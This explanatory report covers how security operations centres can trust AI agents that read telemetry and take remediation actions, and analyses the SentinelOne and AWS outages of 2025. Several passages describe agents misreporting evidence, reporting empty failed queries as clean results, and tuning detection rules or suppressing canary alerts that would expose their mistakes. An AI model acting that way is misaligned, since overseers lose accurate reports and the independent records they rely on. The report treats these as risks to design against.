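# What a Security Operations Centre Can Trust When AI Agents Handle Its Telemetry and Remediation

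## What a security operations centre sees and what its AI agents do

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and tools that monitor an organisation's computer systems, investigate signs of attack and respond to them. Some organisations run their own and others buy the service from a provider. Analysts handle alerts, engineers maintain the tools and write detection rules, and a manager or chief information security officer (CISO) is responsible for the SOC.

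Many SOCs now also use AI agents. An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, connected to tools. It can choose and carry out a sequence of steps towards a goal, such as searching the logs, looking up an address, disabling an account and writing the report. It reads the evidence of an attack and may also change the systems that produce that evidence. A SOC that uses an agent has to know which of the agent's statements and actions to rely on, and how to find out when one is wrong.

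### One suspicious login

Suppose an employee in London signs in to her email at 9.00, and at 9.40 someone signs in to the same account from Singapore. The company's identity service, the system that checks passwords, logs the account, time, network address and device for each login. These entries are part of the SOC's telemetry, meaning the logs, metrics, traces and alerts that systems produce about their own activity. The entries don't record a city, so software infers "Singapore" from the network address. An employee whose traffic runs through a relay abroad can therefore appear to have travelled when she hasn't.

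Copies of both entries go to the SIEM (security information and event management) system, which collects and searches security logs and raises alerts. A rule in the SIEM compares consecutive logins. The two cities are nearly 11,000 kilometres apart, so the user would have had to travel at more than 16,000 kilometres an hour, and the SIEM raises an "impossible traveler" alert. This depends on the entries arriving soon after the logins. In an interview with PCQuest, Aaron Bugal of the security company Sophos advised SOCs to test whether applications still produce useful logs under heavy load or attack, and to collect logs from critical systems in near real time where a fifteen-minute wait would be too risky.

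The next step is triage, the first decision on whether to close an alert, investigate it or escalate it. A junior ("tier 1") analyst usually makes this decision, and closing the alert is nearly always correct. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the research literature, cites measurements from one large SOC where only about 0.01% of daily alerts, or one in ten thousand, belonged to real attacks. At that rate, a filter that wrongly flags one benign alert in a hundred still passes on about a hundred false alarms for every alert from a real attack.

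If the alert survives triage, the analyst investigates. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes this work, drawing on fourteen months in a university SOC where two of the researchers worked shifts as analysts. For a typical network alert, the analyst checks the reputation of the outside address, searches the SIEM for the internal machine that contacted it, looks up which device held that machine's address at the time, and then finds the device's owner in another system. Each query depends on the previous answer, so analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs. For the Singapore login, the analyst would also want to check the employee's laptop for a password-stealing program, which could explain the login. They would do this through EDR (endpoint detection and response), software on computers that records activity, blocks threats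 and accepts response commands.

If the login turns out to be hostile, the analyst limits the attack, for example by disabling the account or isolating the laptop from the network. This is called containment. It is one kind of remediation, which is any change that stops or repairs a fault or an attack. Resetting the password and deleting a mail-forwarding rule that the intruder left behind are also remediation. The analyst then closes the ticket with a report that sets out the evidence, the verdict and the response.

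### The same login with AI agents

An agent can take over any part of this path. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) presents a benchmark for the early part, in which an agent starts from a single alert and searches a live SIEM for evidence before deciding whether to escalate. An earlier benchmark gave the agent a preselected file of network traffic, so it didn't have to work out what to look for.

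An analyst starts the agent that Banstola and colleagues built for the university SOC by entering a ticket number. The model then works out what information it still needs, calls a tool and reads the reply, repeating these steps until it can draft a report with a verdict and a recommendation. All its tools are read-only, so a run that goes wrong wastes an investigation but changes nothing in the SOC's systems. The researchers estimate that the most frequent users saved 30 to 50% of their time per ticket, but the manual times in that comparison came from the analysts' recollection.

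Other SOCs give their agents tools that can make changes to systems. According to PCQuest's interview, autonomous functions at Sophos review, resolve and close more than half of the cases in its managed service, and some protective steps, such as preventing a user from opening new sessions, can begin before the investigation ends. An agent with that authority would cut off the Singapore session before finding out who was behind it.

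SOCs have long automated responses with scripts that carry out fixed steps when a certain alert fires. In TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, a Splunk executive argues that a faulty script usually had a plain cause, such as a misfired rule or a missing data source, whereas an agent interprets context and makes judgement calls along the way. Splunk sells SOC software, but the argument does not depend on its products.

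### Where the person stands

SOCs involve people before, during or after an agent's action. With a "human in the loop", the agent proposes to disable the London employee's account and an analyst must approve first. With a "human on the loop", the agent disables the account itself while an analyst watches and can stop or reverse the action. In the third arrangement, the agent disables the account with no analyst involved, and people learn of it afterwards from the ticket or from an employee who cannot log in. One SOC may use all three for different actions.

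When an AI agent acts quickly, having an analyst watch it is closer to having no analyst than it sounds. The analyst can interrupt an investigation that lasts hours, but disabling an account takes a moment, and by the time it appears on the analyst's screen, the analyst can only undo it.

The argument for letting agents act is mostly about time. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026), a survey of 250 security leaders and practitioners, reports that alerts wait an average of 55 minutes before an analyst picks them up and that a thorough investigation takes about 75 minutes on average. Kohgadai compares these times with the average of 29 minutes that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, criminal intruders take to move on from the first machine they enter. He is director of product marketing at Prophet Security, which sells an AI analyst, so he has a commercial interest in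 the comparison. The survey's medians are much lower, at 23 minutes for the wait and about 45 for the investigation, but an intruder moving at CrowdStrike's average pace would still move on before the investigation was finished.

Practitioners disagree about whether to automate response. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, interviewed 25 of them from 17 organisations. One analyst considered automated response too risky. Another thought delay was the greater danger, since an administrator can unlock a wrongly locked account the next day. Both could be right, because the harm depends on the account. A clerk who is wrongly locked out loses a morning's email, but locking an account that runs a payment system may stop payments. Whether an action should need human approval therefore depends on how much harm it does before someone reverses it, and on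 whether anyone can reverse it at all. Approval protects only to the extent that the approver checks the action.

### Record, reading, action and result

To close the ticket on the Singapore login, the SOC has to rely on four things, any of which can be wrong while the others are right.

- The record: did this happen? The log entry has to be genuine, and no entry that matters may be missing.
- The reading: what does it mean? The same two entries fit an intruder and an employee behind a foreign relay.
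- The action: did it take place, and was it right? A ticket may contain the words "account disabled" when the command failed, or when it hit the wrong account.
- The result: did it work? An open session can outlast the disabling of its account, so the SOC needs a postcondition, a stated fact about the system that must hold after an action if the action worked. Here it could be that no request from the Singapore address succeeds after 10.05.

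The university analysts treated several of these separately without anyone telling them to. Banstola and colleagues compared the agent's drafts with the final reports that six analysts filed on 108 tickets. The analysts reused the draft's content, in whole or in part, on 91% of tickets, but kept its verdict on only 67% and its recommended action on 69%. These rates measure agreement rather than accuracy, because the analysts had seen the agent's reasoning before they decided and had chosen which tickets to give it.

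Screenshots persuaded the analysts to accept the agent's record of its lookups. At first the agent reported the results as text, and the analysts did not accept them even though they were correct, because a model can invent a result that reads just like a real one. They used the agent on three tickets in more than four weeks. The researchers then had the tool software capture a screenshot of every page it consulted. The model handled only text, so it could not have produced these images. Use then rose sharply, and analysts kept at least some of the screenshots on 90% of the later tickets.

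However, a screenshot does not show that the agent interpreted the evidence correctly. In one case, a Windows computer had contacted a harmless address-lookup service that some password-stealing malware also uses. The alert cited a known sample of that malware as background, but the agent reported the sample as if it were on the computer. It also looked the sample up on a malware reference site, though even a genuine page about the malware would not have been evidence about that computer. More often, the agent lacked local knowledge. It called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of them as benign. Of those 26, 15 involved a type of network tunnel that students at this university routinely set up. A manager whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed similarly complained that a model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as data theft.

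### When one agent handles all four

In the manual version of the Singapore case, the work is split among several people and systems. The identity service writes the record, the SIEM keeps a copy, and an analyst reads it. An administrator in another team often disables the account, and the help desk hears about it if the wrong person loses access. The separation is never complete, and in a small SOC one person may do most of the work. In Kohgadai's survey, 18% of SOCs have fewer than five full-time analysts. Still, a colleague or tool that has not made the same mistake usually has a chance to catch it.

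Suppose one agent has the tools for every step, and the intruder has registered his own phone as a way to recover the account. The agent concludes that someone stole a password, so it resets the password, confirms the change, and closes the ticket. Every sentence of its report is true, but the intruder can still use the phone to get back in. The agent based both the repair and the test on the same misreading, so the test could not expose the error. A colleague who started from the account's settings rather than the agent's summary would have a fair chance of spotting the phone.

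Wide permissions also put the record at risk. An agent that can tune detection rules or switch off a noisy log source can remove the entries that would have shown its mistake. A SOC therefore needs independent evidence, meaning a record that the system being checked can neither alter nor delete. Bugal's advice to send logs to protected storage that nobody can rewrite serves that purpose, although he has attackers in mind. The university's screenshots are only partly independent, since the model could not forge them but chose which pages to look up.

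Some vendors want to go in the opposite direction. Conifers, which sells an agent-based SOC platform, argues in an article contributed to The Hacker News (2026) that SOCs lose most of their time in the handoffs between stages, so agents should span threat intelligence, detection, investigation and remediation and pass context to one another. The article cites the SOC-CMM 2026 Maturity Report, a survey of roughly 200 SOCs in which about 10% of respondents said AI had delivered excellent value and 71% saw some value or none. Conifers' own explanation is that the 10% had connected their agents across stages, but none of the survey figures it quotes test this.

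During a handoff, someone else looks at the evidence, although the complaint about handoffs is fair. In Conifers' design, every closed investigation adjusts the next detection. This makes it a closed loop, meaning that the system acts on a measurement and its action changes the next measurement. If an agent wrongly closes the Singapore alert as harmless travel and the detection rule adapts, the next login of that kind may raise no alert.

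### How far SOCs let agents act in 2026

The SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), a survey of 444 people who work in security operations, found that 79% use AI or machine learning tools but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. SANS is a training organisation that takes sponsorship from vendors. In interviews that Thurner and colleagues conducted from January 2025 to April 2026, most participants preferred assistance over automation for triage. But the CISOs generally considered automation essential at their volume of alerts, and one, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had already deployed a language model to triage "impossible traveler" alerts.

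The most detailed figures on how much authority AI agents hold come from companies that sell them. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 14% of security professionals said that AI in their SOC can act independently, including some remediation, 70% that it can act with human approval, and 13% that it only recommends. Among Kohgadai's respondents who already use AI, 44% let it recommend actions that a person then executes, 30% let it carry out low-risk actions automatically, 13% extend that to medium-risk actions, and 13% confine it to read-only triage. None granted full autonomy. The share whose SOC lets AI act alone on something is therefore 14% in Darktrace's survey and 43% in Kohgadai's. The wording probably accounts for part of the gap, because a SOC that quarantines emails automatically but requires approval to disable an account could truthfully tell Darktrace that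 its AI acts with human approval. Kohgadai's percentages also rest on only about a hundred people, the 40% of his sample who run AI in their SOC.

Closing an alert is an action, though neither question treats it as one. A wrongly closed alert leaves an intruder in place, just as a failed containment does. Only 57% of Kohgadai's AI users require a person to review every verdict before closure, which suggests that agents in many SOCs already close some alerts without anyone reading them.

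Other vendors emphasise a gap between what security teams believe about AI and what they do with it. In a survey by the automation company Torq (2026), 92% of respondents were confident in AI for containment, but 37% used it for that. Strike48's *The State of Agentic Security 2026* (2026) surveyed 100 security leaders, of whom 84% agreed that agents should do first-level work and 22% were ready to automate its basic tasks. Vendors benefit from the impression that their products are ready and only customers are hesitating, but customers may have reasons to hesitate. *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights* (Bromiley, 2026) reports that about two-thirds of practitioners had followed AI guidance in a wrong direction at least once in the past year. Bromiley works for Prophet Security, so this finding runs against his employer's interest. In the same survey, 7% of the organisations using AI called their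 deployment fully autonomous.

Security staff disagree about how much they have delegated to AI. Darktrace found that 18% of CISOs, but only 9% of threat analysts, thought their SOC's AI could act independently.

Vendors commonly recommend that a SOC start by requiring approval for an agent's actions and widen its authority as it builds a track record. In Help Net Security's *I underestimated how fast security teams would trust AI to act*, a contributor from the vendor Exaforce describes customers doing this. However, a track record of agreement with analysts across the whole queue reveals almost nothing about missed attacks. If one alert in ten thousand is a real attack, a program that closed every alert unread would be right 99.99% of the time. Recall, the share of real threats that the AI caught, does account for missed attacks, but only 25% of organisations in Bromiley's survey track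 it.

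## SentinelOne, May 2025: an automated repair that cut off the security console

On 29 May 2025, an unattended automated repair at SentinelOne, an American company that sells EDR, removed the network routes behind its management console. SentinelOne's commercial customers could no longer see or control the security software on their computers. The tool responsible was conventional automation, not an AI agent, but the case still applies to agents because an agent with permission to repair systems also has to decide whether a difference between two configurations is an error, and which of the two to keep.

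### The empty route table

SentinelOne was moving its platform to "infrastructure as code", in which engineers write the intended configuration of servers and networks in files, and software changes the real systems to match. The method relies on complete files. SentinelOne's engineers had historically configured networks by hand, without using such files, and part of the platform still ran on an older control system that the company planned to retire.

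In its root cause analysis, SentinelOne (2025) traced the outage to that older system, which started automatically when a new account was created. Because of a flaw in its comparison function, the system misidentified discrepancies in the network configuration and overwrote the live settings with the version it held as correct. SentinelOne no longer kept its network configuration there, so the system restored an empty route table.

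A route table lists where a network should send traffic for each destination. Without its entries, servers cannot reach one another even if they are all running normally. The tables belonged to Transit Gateways, which are hubs that join separate networks within Amazon Web Services (AWS), SentinelOne's main cloud provider.

The software carried out its action as commanded, but it had misjudged which table was correct, which was the live one. The root cause analysis mentions no check of the result. A simple postcondition, such as "the console still responds", would have failed soon after the change, and a rule against replacing a full table with an empty one would have prevented the change. An AI agent might have found the empty table suspicious, but it might equally have trusted the stored version because it was the official backup, as many engineers would.

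### Thirteen minutes to notice, six hours to repair

SentinelOne published a timeline in UTC, from which the intervals follow.

| Time (UTC) | Event | Time since deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 13:37 | The control system deletes the routes | |
| 13:50 | Internal monitoring alerts SentinelOne's engineers | 13 min |
| 13:55 | Customers begin to report problems | 18 min |
| 14:27 | Engineers find the missing routes | 50 min |
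| 14:50 | First notice appears on the customer portal | 1 h 13 min |
| 18:27 | SentinelOne emails all customers | 4 h 50 min |
| 20:05 | Engineers confirm that all routes are back | 6 h 28 min |
| 10:00, 30 May | Systems finish processing the data backlog | 20 h 23 min |

Engineers found the fault 37 minutes after the first alert, but needed another five hours and 38 minutes to repair it. They had to restore some routes by hand, and the work took even longer because customers' systems were split between the old and new architectures.

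The end time of the outage is less exact than it appears in the table. SentinelOne announced at 19:41 that every customer had console access again, 24 minutes before its engineers confirmed the last routes and began to validate that access. Barracuda (2025), a security company that builds SentinelOne's product into its own managed service, put the recovery at 19:30. A SOC can check more reliably that access is back by logging in and running a query than by relying on the announcement.

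SentinelOne reported that the software on customers' computers kept detecting and blocking threats throughout the outage, since it is designed to work without a constant connection to the cloud. The company also said it lost no security data, although the data arrived late. The outage did not affect its US federal customers, who use a separate AWS environment.

Commercial customers lost access to the console, their data and the interface through which other software, including AI agents, sends queries and commands. Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* reported that security teams could not see what the product had blocked or take response actions by hand. Managed response services, in which outside analysts handle a customer's alerts, also lost visibility, so companies that had hired one to watch their SentinelOne alerts had no second view of them. Barracuda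 warned customers that their computers might be missing from its dashboard. IsDown's *Outage in Secureworks* (2025), an aggregator's copy of another security provider's notice, records disruption to detections and telemetry from all of that provider's SentinelOne integrations.

If the Singapore login had happened that afternoon, the employee's laptop could still have blocked a known password-stealing program. An intruder using a valid password and ordinary administration tools is harder for software to detect alone, and no analyst could have checked the activity. The first notice appeared on the portal after 73 minutes, while intruders take an average of 29 minutes to move beyond the first machine, according to CrowdStrike.

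### What an absence of alerts can mean

An analyst who saw no new SentinelOne alerts on the afternoon of 29 May could not tell from that alone whether anything was wrong. There may be no alerts because nobody is attacking, because a sensor has stopped, or because the sensor works but its reports don't arrive, as happened that day.

Intruders also silence sensors on purpose. MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques, therefore treats a lack of expected log events as possibly suspicious in its *Sensor Health* entry. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, publishes a detection rule that flags a computer if it raises an alert and then reports no normal activity within a short time. Elastic's guidance lists tampering, a disabled sensor, a shutdown, a crash and deliberate evasion as possible explanations, and recommends checking whether the machine is online and when it last restarted.

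AI agents add another way to make this mistake. Suppose an agent investigating the Singapore login queries the EDR service for detections on the employee's laptop. The request fails, but the connecting tool returns an empty list. The agent could then report that the laptop has no detections, which an analyst would read as evidence that it is clean. Tools for agents should return different responses for a failed request and a successful request with no results.

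A heartbeat is a message that a system sends at regular intervals, so that a missing one may indicate a fault. PromLabs' *End-to-End Watchdog Alerts*, from a training course on the open-source monitoring system Prometheus, describes an alert that fires permanently. An outside service receives the alert and notifies someone if it stops. This checks the whole alerting path as well as the machine that sends the alert. However, a sensor can keep sending heartbeats after its detection rules have stopped working.

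A canary event tests more than a heartbeat does, because it is a harmless event that should raise an alert, such as a test file for the EDR software on one designated laptop to flag. If the file produces no alert while the laptop's heartbeats still arrive, the sensor is running, but either the detection has failed or the alert was lost on its separate route. If both alerts and heartbeats stop, the sensor may have failed or the path may be broken. The best clue then is the number of computers that have stopped reporting. One suggests a problem on that laptop, while thousands in the same minute suggest a problem with the path.

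A canary tests only the parts of the alert path that it passes through. Prometheus' *Alerting* recommends one test of the whole path, through to the email that a person receives, rather than separate alerts on each component. Stapelberg (2015) set up a daily test alert in Prometheus with its own delivery setting, so that he could not break it by accident while changing something else. But his example sends real alerts to a team's pager and the test alert to an email address, so the test would still succeed if the pager setting were wrong. A daily test at a random hour would also have had only about a one in four chance of falling within the six and a half hours when SentinelOne's routes were missing. In a SOC whose AI agents adjust detection rules after each closed case, an agent may suppress the canary as a recurring false alarm.

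### Alarms on missing data

Heartbeats and canaries both need an alarm that reacts to missing data, and the right reaction depends on the signal. AWS's *Configuring how CloudWatch alarms treat missing data*, part of the manual for Amazon's monitoring service, lists four settings. An alarm can treat a missing reading as good, treat it as bad, keep its current state, or, by default, switch to "insufficient data" when all recent readings are missing. "Good" suits a counter that produces readings only when errors occur, because it is normally silent. For a heartbeat, AWS re:Post's *Understanding CloudWatch Alarm Evaluation* recommends "bad". A heartbeat alarm set to "good" will show OK when the sensor is dead.

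Even with the right setting, an alarm can sound late. In one example in the manual, an alarm needs three bad readings but checks the last five, and it stays at OK as long as one of those five is an old good reading. With readings every five minutes, the alarm would sound about 25 minutes after the data stopped, which on 29 May would have been after the first customer complaints.

A more serious gap affects alarms that use one query to watch many data series, such as one per laptop. If a single series disappears, CloudWatch marks it as OK regardless of the setting, which applies only when every series disappears. An intruder who stopped one laptop from sending data would therefore clear its alarm, while an outage like SentinelOne's would trigger the alarm as intended.

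AWS also cautions that readings from its servers can go missing even when the servers are healthy. It advises customers not to count missing readings as bad if an alarm can stop or restart a server. By the same logic, silence from a security sensor should prompt another test or a call to a person before any repair.

### Monitoring that fails with the system it monitors

None of these checks helps if it fails together with the system it checks. On 29 May, SentinelOne's internal monitoring kept working and alerted engineers after 13 minutes, but the company struggled to keep customers informed. It acknowledged that it had no central, well-known place for status notices outside its production AWS infrastructure. Gaps in its internal procedures also delayed the details from reaching its communications staff. After the portal notices, it answered questions on Reddit at 17:36, almost an hour before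 it emailed customers.

A vendor's status page can be the quickest way for a SOC to tell a broken connection from a disabled sensor. Allie Mellen, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Cybersecurity Dive that vendors need an "out-of-band" channel for news of outages, one that does not depend on the failed system, such as an independent public status page.

Larger companies have had the same problem. When Google's cloud failed in June 2025, its status page also failed, and the first notice came about an hour late, according to a copy of Google's report published by its customer Ventrata. During the AWS outage of 20 October 2025, the monitoring company Datadog could not update its status page and used banners inside its product instead, according to its report *Multiple products impacted with data delays* (2025). The outage also disrupted its on-call notifications, which alert engineers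 to faults.

Buying a status page from another company may not remove the shared dependency. Atlassian sells one such product, Statuspage, and on the same day, customers who were not already logged in could not post updates between 06:48 and 09:30 UTC (Atlassian, 2025). Atlassian's login service relied on a database in the affected AWS region, and the switch to a backup in another region failed.

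Grafana Labs' *How we use metamonitoring Prometheus servers to monitor all other Prometheus servers* (2021) describes a design that avoids much of this. The company, which makes monitoring software, runs a few servers in different parts of the world that monitor one another and all its other monitoring servers. An outside mechanism raises the alarm if these servers' own alerts stop. A SOC could copy the idea with a small program hosted outside both its own network and the vendor's cloud. Every few minutes, the program would log in to the console, request a record known to exist, and call someone by a separate route if the record did not come back.

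### The fixes and the next outage

SentinelOne announced that it would audit its automatic triggers so that nothing could start the old control system again, and finish moving customers to the new architecture sooner. It had backed up the current routes and was testing automated recovery. It also sped up its plans for an independently operated public status page and added communications staff to its procedures for serious incidents. These measures address this tool and the slow recovery, but none of them limits what an automated repair may delete, so another tool with an outdated configuration could cause the same failure.

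The status page was running by the October outage, which AWS traced to a fault in the name lookup for one of its databases. SentinelOne's *[NA1] Service Interruption due to AWS Outage* (2025) opened at 09:55 UTC on 20 October, about three hours after the AWS outage began, but it does not record when SentinelOne's services failed. The wording was close to May's: the product still protected customers' computers, threat reports were late but not lost, and managed response services would have "impacted visibility". Console access returned by 11:29, but further AWS problems affected consoles and incoming data that afternoon, and SentinelOne did not finish processing the delayed data until the next day.

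Customers can learn from an independent status page that they have lost visibility, but the page does not prevent the loss. In its annual report for the year to January 2026, SentinelOne said that its platform still runs primarily on AWS and that it expects further interruptions. The same report describes Wayfinder, a service that uses AI agents to triage alerts, but those agents cannot triage alerts that have not reached them. SentinelOne's *[NA1] Service Interruption* (2026) records that trouble in one AWS zone disrupted the same region again in May 2026.

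The backlog needs careful handling. On 20 October SentinelOne told customers to expect a surge of delayed alerts, which it said "does not indicate new or ongoing threats". That is true of the surge as a whole, but any single alert in it may record a real attack from hours earlier. After another outage on 2 November 2025, SentinelOne reported that its own analysts were investigating the alerts from the disruption. A person or AI agent working through such a backlog has to go by the time of each event, not the time its alert arrived. Otherwise an intrusion that began at nine in the morning looks as if it began at noon, and the search for what the intruder did misses the first three hours.

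## Amazon Web Services, October 2025: automation acting on false health signals

The October 2025 AWS outage, which again disrupted SentinelOne, began when software that maintains network addresses emptied the record for a database service. Hours later, other software took healthy servers out of use because its tests gave false results. Both programs followed fixed rules and no AI agent was involved, but an agent that acts on telemetry can fail in the same ways. AWS published enough detail to follow the failure step by step. Times in this section are US Pacific (UTC−7), as in AWS's account.

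### How a clean-up job emptied a live record

DynamoDB is a database service that many other AWS services depend on. To connect to it, a program first looks up its name in the domain name system (DNS), which returns the numerical address of one of hundreds of load balancers. These spread requests across DynamoDB's servers. AWS updates the DNS records whenever it adds capacity or equipment fails, and it uses software to do this because there are hundreds of thousands of records to maintain.

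AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two components. A Planner periodically writes a plan listing the load balancers for each name and how much traffic each should get. An Enactor then enters the plan in Route 53, the AWS service that answers DNS lookups. AWS runs three Enactors in separate Availability Zones (isolated groups of data centres) so that plans still get applied if one zone fails.

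Before an Enactor starts on a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through the names one by one, which normally takes little time. On the night of 19 October, it went as follows:

1. One Enactor passed the check and began to apply its plan, but fell far behind.
2. The Planner kept producing new plans, and a second Enactor applied one of the newest to every name.
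3. The second Enactor started a clean-up job, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At the same moment, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main name for the region and wrote its old plan over the new one. The result of its check was out of date by then.
5. The clean-up job deleted the old plan, which was now the live one, and every address for that name disappeared.

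AWS engineer Craig Howard explained the delay in a conference talk, and Kazuya published a machine-made transcript of it in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. The Enactors take turns using a lock, a record that shows which of them may write. An Enactor that finds the lock taken waits and tries again. Normally all three wait about equally often, but this time one failed to get the lock several times in a row. In Howard's illustration, it is still working on plan 110 when the others have reached 145 and 146.

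The lock ensured that only one Enactor wrote to a name at a time, but not that it wrote the newest plan. Repeating the check at the moment of writing would have stopped the old plan. The clean-up job had a similar gap, because it compared each plan's age with that of the plan its own Enactor had just applied and did not check which plan was in use. This is a race condition, a fault in which the outcome depends on the order in which two processes finish.

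### Why the automation could not repair the record

New plans kept arriving, but a safety feature stopped them from restoring the addresses. With every update, an Enactor also saves a pointer to the previously live plan so that an operator can return to it, and if either change fails, neither is applied. After the clean-up there was no live plan to point to, so the pointer could not be saved and the update failed. Running three Enactors protects against the loss of one machine, but all three had the same flaw, so none could proceed. Engineers had to repair the record by hand.

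Meanwhile, lookups returned a successful response containing no addresses. Howard pointed out that DNS correctly gives the same response when someone asks for a type of address that a name does not have. Nothing in the response indicated a fault, as when an EDR query fails but returns an empty list of detections.

The responsible team alone received hundreds of alarms. One pointed directly at the cause, but engineers needed 15 minutes to find it among the rest. Many of their repair tools relied on a working Enactor, and the plans' long machine-generated identifiers were hard to work with late at night. The engineers traced the outage to DynamoDB's DNS records after 50 minutes and restored them by 2:25 AM, two hours and 37 minutes after the deletion. Some customers waited up to 15 minutes longer because computers temporarily store DNS responses, including empty ones.

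In Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), Lorin Hochstein lists five mechanisms that combined to cause the failure: the duplicate Enactors, the lock, the clean-up, the all-or-nothing updates and the rollback pointer. AWS had added each one to make the system more reliable. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) argues more generally that such automation removes common failures but introduces rarer ones that can be much worse.

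Incident reports alone can't establish this, since nobody writes one when a repair succeeds, but some rough availability figures are consistent with it. InfoQ's *Race Condition in DynamoDB DNS System* quotes Roman Siewko, a consultant who put AWS's availability over five years at 99.95%, or about 22 hours of downtime. He put this outage at about 15 hours, roughly two-thirds of that total.

### Health checks that failed on healthy servers

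The outage continued after DynamoDB recovered. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, tracks its physical machines with software that depends on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, that software had to re-establish contact with so many machines that attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added more work to the queue. At 4:14 AM engineers began limiting new requests and restarting selected hosts, which broke the cycle. By 5:28 AM customers could start new servers again, but the system that distributes network settings now had a backlog, so a new server could be running without a working network connection.

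AWS's Network Load Balancer (NLB) service has a separate subsystem that regularly tests its nodes and the servers behind them, and takes any that fail out of DNS. On 20 October this subsystem brought new servers into service before their network settings had reached them. Some tests failed even though the node and the servers behind it were healthy, and the next test might pass. The subsystem therefore kept rapidly removing nodes and servers from DNS and restoring them, which engineers call flapping.

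The flapping put extra load on the checking subsystem, which slowed down. The delayed checks triggered automatic failover, which takes an entire zone's capacity out of service by directing traffic away from it. Customers' connections failed where the remaining zones could not carry the load. According to AWS, these errors began at 5:30 AM, and its monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 AM. Engineers disabled automatic failover at 9:36 AM, which returned all the healthy nodes to service and resolved the connection errors. They re-enabled failover at 2:09 PM, shortly after EC2 recovered.

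Some automated responses that day were harder to reverse. Two began repairs before the necessary new servers were available. From 7:04 AM, failed health checks caused the termination of servers used by Lambda, which runs customers' code, while AWS was still struggling to start replacements. Redshift, a data warehouse service, automatically replaces hosts whose credentials expire. It began replacements that it could not complete, leaving some customers' databases unusable until the following morning.

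AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass an account-data subsystem if requests to that subsystem failed. On 20 October the subsystem responded to requests but returned invalid data, which caused the Support Center to shut out legitimate customers for almost three hours.

### Closed loops and observability

A health checker and the servers it tests form a closed loop, since each removal or return affects the next round of checks. Such a loop can reduce error, as when a thermostat turns off the heating in a room that is too warm, but in the NLB service it increased error. False failures led to removals and returns, which slowed the checker, and the slower checks led to the removal of still more capacity.

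The loop went wrong because a check could fail for two reasons, a broken server or a network path that was not ready, and the checker treated both as a broken server. The system lacked what control theory, the mathematics of steering systems by feedback, calls observability. A system is observable if someone who knows its inputs and watches its outputs for a while can work out its internal state. Rudolf Kálmán introduced the idea for linear systems. Software companies use the word more loosely to mean collecting logs, metrics and traces, but a SOC can collect a great deal of telemetry and still be unable to infer the fact it needs.

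Suppose a check measures only the total response time y = s + p, where s is the server delay and p is the network path delay, and both stay constant. A reading of 200 milliseconds fits either a slow server on a fast path or a fast server on a slow path. Repeating the check gives the same sum each time, so more readings can't show which is slow.

Kálmán's test represents each measurement as a row of coefficients, here (1, 1), and adds a row for what the same measurement would show at the next step. The unknowns can be recovered only if there are as many independent rows as unknowns. Because nothing changes between steps, the second row is also (1, 1), which leaves one independent row for two unknowns. A timer on the server would measure s alone and add the row (1, 0), so subtracting s from the total would give the other delay.

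For AWS, the equivalent of that timer would have been to run a test on the server or check with the network system whether the server's settings had arrived. The flapping was also a clue, since a broken server usually stays broken.

However, flapping can hide a fault from the people on call. Cloudsoft's *consequences of bad health checks in aws application load balancer* describes an application whose health check required a response from its database. Under heavy load the database slowed down, the checks failed, and the load balancer removed the application servers. With no traffic, the database recovered, the servers passed their checks, and the traffic returned, restarting the cycle. The company's alarm alerted someone only if the site was down for 15 minutes straight, and each cycle was shorter. An alarm on total downtime per hour, or on the number of server removals, would have caught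 the problem.

### A limit on removals

AWS's remedy for NLB was to limit the capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover. A hypothetical example shows the benefit and the drawback of this limit. A service has 100 nodes and needs 70 of them to carry its traffic, which is spread evenly over the nodes in service.

| Case | Nodes removed | Nodes in service | Load per node in service | Outcome |
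|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 false failures, no limit | 35 | 65, all healthy | 108% | The service fails |
| 35 false failures, limit of 10 | 10 | 90, all healthy | 78% | The service works |
| 20 real failures, no limit | 20 | 80, all healthy | 88% | The service works |
| 20 real failures, limit of 10 | 10 | 90, of which 10 are broken | 78% | About 11% of requests fail |

In the first case, the overload would also slow the remaining nodes, so the next round of checks could fail for a genuine reason, and the automation would then appear to have been right. The last case shows the limit's drawback, which is that it leaves broken nodes in service when the failures are real. This is often acceptable, since losing one request in nine is better than losing the whole service, but someone has to make that choice for each system.

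Widely used software already has such limits. Envoy, an open-source program that passes traffic between servers, removes at most 10% of a group by default, according to Envoy's *Outlier detection (proto)*. It also reduces flapping, in which a server is repeatedly removed and returned, by keeping the server out for 30 seconds the first time, 60 the second, and so on up to five minutes.

Another safeguard is to stop acting on health checks once too many of them fail, because a fault in the checks is then a plausible explanation. Envoy's *Panic threshold* gives a default of 50% availability, below which Envoy sends traffic either to every server in the group, healthy or not, or to none. AWS load balancers also "fail open" and send traffic to every server, but by default only when none is healthy. Neither default would have helped in the example, where 65% of the nodes still appear healthy. An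 operator would have to set the threshold at 70% or higher, which requires knowing how many nodes the service needs.

Limiting how fast automation can remove servers gives weaker protection than limiting how many it can remove in total. Kubernetes, which runs applications across many servers, moves work off servers that stop reporting. According to Huawei Cloud's *What Should I Do If a Pod Fails to Be Evicted?*, it clears at most one server every ten seconds by default, and one every 100 seconds when a large number are down. AWS's *Kubernetes pod failover through network disconnections* puts the threshold for treating a zone as unhealthy at 55% of its servers, and says the slower rate drops to zero in clusters of 50 servers or fewer. At one removal every ten seconds, the example service would fall below 70 nodes after about five minutes, without reaching the 55% threshold. That may be enough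 time for an alarm to go off, but probably not for a person to understand it.

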